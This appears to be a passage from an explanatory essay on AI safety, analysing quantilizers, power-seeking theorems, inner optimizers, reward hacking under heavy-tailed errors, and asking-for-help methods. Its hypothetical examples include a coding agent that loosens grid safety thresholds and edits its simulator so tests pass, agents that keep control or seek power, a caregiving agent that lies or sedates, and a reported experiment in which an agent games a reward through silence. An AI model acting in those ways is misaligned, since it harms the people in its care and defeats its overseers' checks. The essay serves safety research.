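Demski came to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point. Each round of selection can multiply the risk of catastrophe by 1/q. With a starting risk of one in a million and q = 0.1, the upper bound on the risk reaches 100% after six rounds. The process might still work if each round made systems much better at recognizing catastrophes. For example, if the first round carried a risk of one in 100,000 and every later round carried half the risk of the one before, the total would never exceed one in 50,000. But earlier systems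 would have to estimate those risks, and a single bad estimate could lead to catastrophe.

Random selection can also spread errors, because a poor scoring method produced by one draw helps choose the next systems. Demski expected many systems to be as coherent as the desired one but to have different values. If catastrophic systems are more common than the small fraction q needed to find a good one, the bound guarantees nothing. One proposed fix is to sample only slight modifications of a trusted system, but a single changed answer could defeat this fix if it led the system to approve a successor with the opposite values.

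A brain-like agent's human model would supply a base distribution, so the agent might not need this process to find one. But risk would still accumulate across any chain of successors. Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.01 builds another with the same q, and the second learns its base distribution from the first's behavior. A harmful action could then become up to 10,000 times as common as it is among people. If the second instead samples from the original human distribution, its own harmful actions can be at most 100 times as common. A safe successor would therefore have to inherit the base distribution as well as the sampling rule.

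### Power-seeking

A quantilizer might also seek power without building anything. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove that many kinds of agent tend to keep their options open under most goals. Their central idea is retargetability, meaning that changing an agent's goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

The video game Pac-Man illustrates this. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose a goal assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in some order. A maximizer chooses death under two of the six possible orders and survival under the other four. Survival is favored simply because it leads to more outcomes, and the theory counts keeping more outcomes within reach as power.

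The same reasoning covers quantilizers, satisficers, agents that minimize their score, and agents that take the best of several random draws. If the larger set of outcomes contains n copies of the smaller one, at least n times as many versions of any goal favor the larger set as favor the smaller.

For quantilizers, the proof requires a uniform base distribution, in which every option is equally likely. The proof swaps two outcomes, such as death and the cherry, and shows that the agent's choices swap too. This is guaranteed only if the swap leaves the base distribution, and therefore the quantilizer's threshold, unchanged. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the result also holds when every option in the larger set is at least as likely as any option in the smaller one. Human behavior will often violate this condition, because people rarely attempt the things that would give them the most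 power.

A small example shows how much difference a human base makes. At night, a caregiving agent can hand control of the house to the family, or keep control and bring about one of two other outcomes. The last three columns give the probability that it hands over control, depending on how its goal ranks doing so.

| Base distribution: hand over, then the other two | q | Ranked best | Ranked second | Ranked worst |
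|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.5 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.5 | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 99.9998%, and one in a million each | 0.01 | 100% | 99.99% | 99.98% |

With the uniform base, the agent is more likely to keep control under two-thirds of the possible rankings. The human base in the second row reverses this. In the third row, the agent again tends to keep control, because each way of keeping control has a probability above q under the base, and the agent can always take its favorite outcome.

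So a human base changes the conclusion only for kinds of power-seeking that are rare compared with q. Hardly anyone seizes control of an institution, but people constantly earn money, acquire tools and try to keep their jobs. A quantilizer with a small q might do these common things under most goals.

The theorem counts possible goals but does not predict which ones developers will choose. Turner and Tadepalli note that it gives no cause for concern if the agent's interests match people's, and that it does not apply to agents that can't be retargeted. Their example is DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015 that never gets out of the first room in the game Montezuma's Revenge, so no reward function can make it go elsewhere. They speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be easier to retarget. The 1/q limit makes a quantilizer harder to retarget by design, but it also makes the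 quantilizer less useful.

### A maximizer inside the agent

All of this assumes the agent's own thinking works as designed. *Embedded Agency* warns that a search through a rich enough space can produce solutions that run their own searches, possibly with a different aim. It also describes a deliberately crude agent in which one part wants accurate beliefs and another uses those beliefs to track its own performance. If the second part becomes much more capable, it may try to fool the first. A brain-like agent's world model and value function have similar roles, though neither has to be an agent itself.

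In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter examine a related argument, the "attention director argument", which they trace to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008.

1. A system that has learned to imitate people does so by predicting their actions.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention and what to think about.
3. Those decisions need a goal, which is to predict accurately.
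4. The best way to achieve most goals is to take complete control of humanity first, if possible, and then devote all resources to the goal.
5. The process that directs attention will realize this and act on it.

Cohen and Hutter reject the argument. They say the fourth step is most plausible for long-term goals, while predicting someone's next action is a short-term goal. Their main objection concerns what the attention-directing process would believe its choices affect. In the simpler of two possible models, a choice affects only the current computation. In the other, the computation runs on a physical computer on Earth, and a choice might affect the outside world through a hardware flaw.

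Engineers build computers to prevent such leaks, so none of the process's choices will have visibly affected the outside world before the computation finished. Anything that happens afterward doesn't affect the prediction's accuracy. Both models therefore fit the process's experience, and it should prefer the simpler one. So it has no reason to look for a leak and is unlikely ever to find one.

Cohen and Hutter argue that the second model adds complexity, even if a system that predicts people must already understand the Earth, including the computer it runs on. That understanding covers only the choices the process actually makes. Comparing options also requires working out what would follow from choices the process doesn't make, so the model needs extra rules connecting those possible choices to the state of a particular machine.

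This is a good defense of a system that only imitates, but most of it does not apply to a brain-like agent. The agent's value function predicts reward, which can depend on events in the world long after a thought has ended. The agent has also often seen its thoughts affect the world, as when thinking about a sock led to a warm foot. And it cannot plan without a model that connects its possible actions to their physical results, so it already uses the kind of model that Cohen and Hutter consider needlessly complex for an imitator.

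Their rebuttal does apply to the separate sampler described earlier, which is close to a pure imitator because it is a copy of the human model that runs without the value function. The copy might still have inherited some distortion, because the original learned about people while reward was guiding the agent's attention. For example, an agent that found complaints unrewarding might have paid little attention to how people respond to them.

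If a process with an inner goal controls only the scores, the 1/q limit still holds for each decision, however wrong the scores are. But the process could steer many decisions in the same direction, which random scoring errors would be unlikely to do. Over ten decisions with q = 0.01, the process could make one particular sequence up to 10²⁰ times as likely as among people. If the process can influence the sampler, there is no fixed limit even on a single decision.

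The idea that a brain-like agent would develop such a process is a conjecture. Reward-guided attention seems more likely to produce a milder distortion than a hidden planner. People put off opening a bill they don't want to pay, and an agent might similarly learn to avoid thoughts that lower its expected reward. It could then overrate a plan because it had never thought through what might go wrong.

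## What if people's behavior is unsafe, or the model of it is wrong?

A quantilizer is only as safe as the behavior it samples. People sometimes lie, steal and take reckless risks, and when such acts score well, an agent with a perfect model of people will do them more often than people do. The model can also be wrong and include harmful acts that no person would commit. Model error is harder to deal with, because a model can predict people almost perfectly on average and still give these acts enough probability that selecting for high scores picks them. A brain-like agent would be especially prone to this error, since no person has ever been in its position. Asking a person whenever the predictions are uncertain is the remedy with the strongest theoretical support, but nobody has a practical version yet.

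### When people behave badly

Suppose one caregiver in 50 responds to the elderly man's complaints by falsely telling him that the heating is on. The lie stops the complaints, so it scores higher than anything else. An agent with q = 0.1 will then lie 20% of the time, and an agent with q = 0.02 will lie every time. The quantilizer's guarantee holds in both cases, but it only limits lying to 1/q times the human rate, which is too weak to protect against a habit this common.

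*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example of the same effect. A language model can give three answers to a question, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy score also rewards an irrelevant feature, which is strongest in the rare answer, so the scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Over the model's ordinary output, better answers tend to score higher, but the worst answer has the highest score. A quantilizer would perform as follows.

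| q | Chance of the worst answer | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.40 |

Moderate selection helps, but below about q = 0.06 the quantilizer does worse than imitation.

Staying close to trusted behavior doesn't help if that behavior includes the harmful act, and in some cases no amount of selection can help. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the exact effect of best-of-n sampling with a few possible outputs and two flawed scores. With one of the scores, performance got worse from the start because selection increasingly favored a bad output that was already easy to reach from the base distribution.

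### When the model is wrong

The agent never has D itself, only an estimate of it, written D̂ here. If the estimate gives no action more than r times its true probability, the limit becomes

Q(a) ≤ D̂(a)/q ≤ r × D(a)/q.

With r = 3 and q = 0.01, hidden cost is at most 300 times the human average. That would be tolerable in many tasks, but ordinary training doesn't keep r small. Developers usually judge a predictive model by its average log loss, as Binz and colleagues did for Centaur. This average barely changes when a model assigns too much probability to things that people never do.

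Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.0001 to an act that no person would commit, and lowers every other probability in proportion. Its average loss rises by only 0.0001, while Centaur's loss on human choices was 0.44. After 10,000 recorded decisions, the data would be only 2.7 times as likely under the correct model as under the flawed one. But if the act scores well, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will commit it 1% of the time. No finite r covers this case, because the act's true probability is zero.

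More generally, let δ be the gap between the model's average loss and the lowest possible loss. The model can assign a total probability of up to about δ to acts that no person would commit, and selection can raise this to δ/q. To keep the agent's chance of such an act below one in 1,000 at q = 0.01, δ would have to be below 0.00001. Nobody could confirm that δ was this small, because the lowest possible loss depends on how random human behavior is.

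The problem is worse for whole plans, because the errors add up across decisions. If a plan has 100 decisions and δ is 0.001 for each, δ for the whole plan is about 0.1, so nearly 10% of the sampled plans could contain something no person would do. That is more than enough to fill the top 1%.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly points out that a reward model's good predictions on its training data do not guarantee good behavior once optimization has shifted the system toward different outputs.

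### Why an ideal imitator has this problem

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that even an ideal learner would allow behavior its teachers would never show. Their agent maximizes a flawed reward, subject to a limit on its KL divergence from an imitator. The imitator has watched trusted people act and predicts what they would do next. It considers every computer program that might describe their behavior, gives shorter programs more weight at first, and shifts weight toward the programs that predict well. This method is called Solomonoff induction, and no real computer can run it exactly.

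Their main theorem shows that when an event occurs for the first time, some policy can get almost the maximum reward while staying close to the imitator. The proof constructs that policy.

1. Take any program that predicts people. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until the event occurs, and then acts to maximize reward.
2. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. The extra instructions describe the event, the reward and a target for how much of it to get, plus a fixed amount of code for the search.
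3. Until the event occurs, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can count against the second one. It keeps at least 1/2^Δ of the first one's weight.
4. When the event occurs, the imitator therefore gives a probability of at least 1/2^Δ to people suddenly starting to maximize reward.

The maximizing policy's divergence from the imitator is at most Δ bits, no matter how safely the people behaved. More data helps only as simple events occur, since an event can be unprecedented only once. Cohen and colleagues prove that the simple events run out extremely slowly. The complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

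The theorem concerns KL divergence, but its proof holds for every sequence of actions, so it also applies to the ratio that a quantilizer limits. If 1/q is at least 2^Δ, a near-maximizing policy satisfies the quantilizer's limit. At q = 0.01, this requires Δ to be below 6.6 bits, which is too few to describe much. A smaller danger remains at that setting, because if the imitator gives maximizing a probability of one in a million, the quantilizer can raise it to one in 10,000. By the earlier calculation for rare disasters, a KL limit of the same size would allow the agent to maximize 38% of the time. Repeated selection removes the quantilizer's advantage, because three rounds at q = 0.01 can multiply a probability by a million.

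Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in Mixtral, a language model that had learned only to predict text. Their agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent's reward was another program's rating of how positive the student's replies were. The KL limit for the whole conversation was either 10 or 20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), compared with a divergence of 4.6 nats for a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

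With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student fell silent too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its allowance in the first few turns to establish the silence. Staying silent then used very little more, because Mixtral assigned a high probability to the pattern continuing. With 10 nats, the agent did the same thing less consistently. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, rated the original Mixtral teacher better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agents and 85% with the 10-nat agents.

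A divergence of 10 nats is enough to pick out something that happens once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers go silent even that often, so Mixtral probably overestimated how often people do this simple, strange thing. This is good evidence that real models make the kind of error the theory predicts, but not that the error matters at q = 0.01, because a quantilizer with a divergence of 10 nats would have a q of one in 22,000. The experiment didn't test whether near-maximal behavior is generally simple to describe, which the theory assumes.

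Limiting total variation distance is worse than limiting KL divergence. Total variation distance depends on differences between probabilities rather than their ratios. Cohen and colleagues show that if designers limit it, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even if the model of people is perfect.

### When the score has extreme errors

Even with a perfect human model, a KL limit can fail if the score is sometimes wildly wrong. In their work on heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues prove this by shifting a little probability to extreme scores. Suppose that under the human model, the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, for any t above 1. The chance of a score above 1,000 is then one in a billion. A policy that gets such scores 1% of the time raises the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. A policy that gets scores above a million once in 100,000 times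 raises the average just as much, with a divergence of 0.0003.

Those policies make the extreme outcomes ten million and ten trillion times as common as before. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make them at most 100 times as common, so this theorem applies to KL penalties but not to quantilizers.

Another of their theorems does apply, because it covers an agent that keeps every action scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. Suppose the score is the true value plus an independent error, and the error has a much heavier tail. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the remaining actions falls back to the base distribution's average, because nearly all the top scores come from large errors. Under these assumptions, a quantilizer with a tiny q does about as well as imitation on average. It can do much worse than imitation if large errors tend to accompany harm, as they do when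 the agent is gaming the score.

Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n sampling with up to 65,536 draws. With normally distributed errors, true value kept rising. In five of the six cases with lognormal or Student-t errors, it peaked at around 100 or 1,000 draws and then declined, and with an even heavier-tailed error it never rose noticeably. The peaks correspond to q = 0.01 and q = 0.001, values a designer might well choose. They also trained a small language model on a reward with an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". Despite a KL penalty, the model filled its text with "the", and its proxy reward passed a billion.

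Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, studied limits on Rényi divergence of any order α above 1. They prove that such a limit keeps the average proxy reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, and that best-of-n sampling has the same protection. The best policy under their limit discards every output that scores below some threshold and multiplies the probability of each remaining one by

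(score − threshold)^(1/(α − 1)),

then rescales. As α grows, the exponent approaches zero, so the outputs above the threshold keep their original proportions and the policy becomes a quantilizer. At α = 2, it is the policy that Huang and colleagues use to make selection more pessimistic.

In language-model experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that the proxy agreed better with a more trusted reward under higher-order limits than under a KL limit. But their theorem shows only that the limits prevent runaway proxy rewards, not that true value improves. It also takes the base distribution as given, so the errors Cohen and colleagues describe remain.

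### What changes for a brain-like agent

The argument about unprecedented events is strongest when the new event is simple to describe. One such event for a brain-like agent is that the caregiver is now a machine. The human model would have to predict what a caregiver would do if she could run a thousand copies of herself, read every message in the house and think for a week between two sentences. The model will produce a prediction, but there is no record of such a caregiver to check it against.

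Even an accurate prediction of human behavior might be worrying. People behave well partly because they get tired, have one body and might be caught. A person without those limits might take advantage of others in ways nobody has yet had the chance to try. Small risks also add up when many copies are running, just as they do over thousands of messages.

The agent also keeps learning, so its estimate of D changes, and gradual changes are hard to notice. If the model's probability for some harmful act grew by 10% a month, it would be about 100 times as high after four years, which is the largest increase a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make.

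Some of the change would come from the agent itself. A family that sees the agent give the man a sedative may start doing so too, and the human model will then correctly learn that people do this. Suppose a share s of the behavior in each new round of learning comes from the agent or from people copying it, and the rest from people acting as they did before. If h is the original human rate of a harmful act, its rate in the model after each round can be as high as

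(1 − s) × h + s × (previous rate)/q.

With s = 10% and q = 1%, the rate can grow about tenfold each round. It stays under control only if s is smaller than q. If s is 0.5%, for example, the rate never exceeds about twice the original. An agent that selects strongly (one with a small q) must therefore learn almost entirely from people it hasn't influenced.

Other AI systems cause the same problem. Much of the writing and computer work that looks human now comes from AI or from people using it. Suppose people take a harmful shortcut once in a million tasks, but AI agents take it once in a thousand and do 30% of the recorded work. A model trained on the whole record would estimate that the shortcut is about 300 times as likely as it is among people. Keyboard actions are the easiest for a brain-like agent to reuse, and they are probably also the most affected.

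### Excluding known harms

If people commit a recognizable kind of harm, designers can filter out the candidate plans that contain it. A filter that catches 99% of the caregivers' lies about the heating reduces them from one plan in 50 to one in 5,000. With q = 0.01, the agent then lies at most 2% of the time rather than every time. The filter will also remove some harmless plans, such as going along with a confused man's belief that it is Sunday. The lies it misses will be the ones that look most like the truth, and selection may favor those.

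The larger difficulty is knowing what to exclude. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical, highly capable coding agent that runs an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and the results of simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so the tests still pass. Designers could forbid either trick once they had thought of it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

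Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this for agents that maximize a score based only on outcomes. Most outcomes turn out to be unattainable, so the agent needs alternatives. To be safe, the score must contain enough information to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives needed. They suggest that the coding agent could need millions or billions of outcomes, each taking perhaps terabytes to specify. The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. An extension allows for groups of similar outcomes, but Marklund and colleagues doubt that this makes the task manageable.

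They also prove that an agent with a poor score can do better than a harmless baseline if a penalty keeps it close enough to that baseline, but it then gives up much of what a capable agent could achieve. A quantilizer makes the same tradeoff, and its list of exclusions can be much shorter than a maximizer's because it needs to cover only the harms that people commit fairly often, at least if the human model is accurate. Exclusion is therefore a reasonable remedy for human misconduct but a poor one for model error, which produces acts that nobody thought to list.

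### Freezing and auditing the human model

Freezing the human model stops it from drifting and from learning from behavior the agent has influenced. Designers could also train it only on records from before AI tools were common. But a frozen model contains no information about new medicines, new technology or the man's new neighbor, so more and more situations will differ from those it was trained on. In a brain-like agent, the human model also depends on the rest of the world model to represent the situation. If the rest keeps learning, its representations may change until the frozen part no longer interprets them correctly. The designers might have to freeze a copy of the whole world model, and then the sampler couldn't use anything the agent learned later.

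An audit can take fewer checks than the 30,000 calculated earlier if designers check the plans that survive selection instead of ordinary draws from the model. If they examine 300 selected plans and find no harm, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of selected plans are harmful. Lowering that bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 selected plans, or 500 hours at a minute each. The result covers only the situations and the score used in the audit, and designers would have to repeat the audit as the model changes. They also have to rely on people recognizing harm in plans that the agent chose because they looked good.

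The agent could also lower the scores of unfamiliar plans. *From Curiosity to Caution* proves that this kind of pessimism improves on best-of-n sampling in a simplified setting that isn't meant to be realistic. The safeguard is easy to add because changing the scores never weakens the 1/q limit, but it makes the agent avoid good new ideas along with bad ones.

### Asking for help

The most direct way to fix model error is to make sure the model never gives an action more probability than people do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. Suppose three plausible models put the chance of fetching a blanket at 70%, 75% and 80%, and the chance of sedation at 0, 0.01% and 0.1%. The imitator uses 70% and 0. Its probabilities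 add up to less than 1 whenever the models disagree, and the remainder is the probability that it asks the person what to do.

As long as the true model is in the set, the cautious imitator gives no action more than its true human probability. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues use this to show that a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person. For a quantilizer, the same inequality makes r at most 1, which restores the original limit of 1/q. The agent must not rescale the lowered probabilities to add up to 1, because that could raise some of them above the human level again.

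A quantilizer would need to ask for help less often than the imitator does. With q = 0.01, it has enough to choose from unless the plausible models agree on less than 1% of the probability. Agreement on whole plans can easily fall below that level. If the models agree on 95% of the probability at each of 100 decisions, they agree on only about 0.6% for the whole plan. The agent would then have to ask for help, or choose shorter plans and accept the compounding from repeated selection.

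Questions take up people's time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator asks less often over time, in the sense that the cubes of its chances of asking have a finite sum. A chance that fell as one over the cube root of the number of decisions, to 10% after 1,000 and 1% after a million, would fall just too slowly to satisfy this. An agent that made a million decisions a day and asked about 1% of them would still ask 10,000 questions daily. The man may also get colder while the agent waits for an answer.

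Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show that, in general, an agent that must avoid irreversible mistakes either keeps asking its mentor forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn by standard methods, the rate of questions can fall toward zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes a rule for this, in which the agent acts on its own when a situation closely resembles ones it has already asked about, and otherwise asks. The agent aims to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does, so it would copy a mentor who is reckless.

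None of these methods is ready for a large model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues say nobody knows how to approximate the cautious imitator efficiently, and no leading language model is trained that way. They think a group of separately trained models might be a step toward it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might not include the true explanation.

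*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) uses such a group. Suppose designers have five models and believe that at least three are safe, without knowing which. In each round, the algorithm draws an output from one of the five at random. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the three lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average of all five. So in any round, a harmful output is no more likely than under the average of the three safe models. After a fixed number of rejections, the algorithm gives no answer. Allowing fewer rounds makes it safer but more likely to give no answer. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by excluding models that prove unsafe on a particular task.

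Several human models could protect a quantilizer in the same way, but only against errors they don't share. If they all learned from records full of AI-written work, they could predict the same action even though no person would take it. None of them would have data on a brain-like agent running a thousand copies of itself, and the person the agent turned to for help would have no experience of that situation either.
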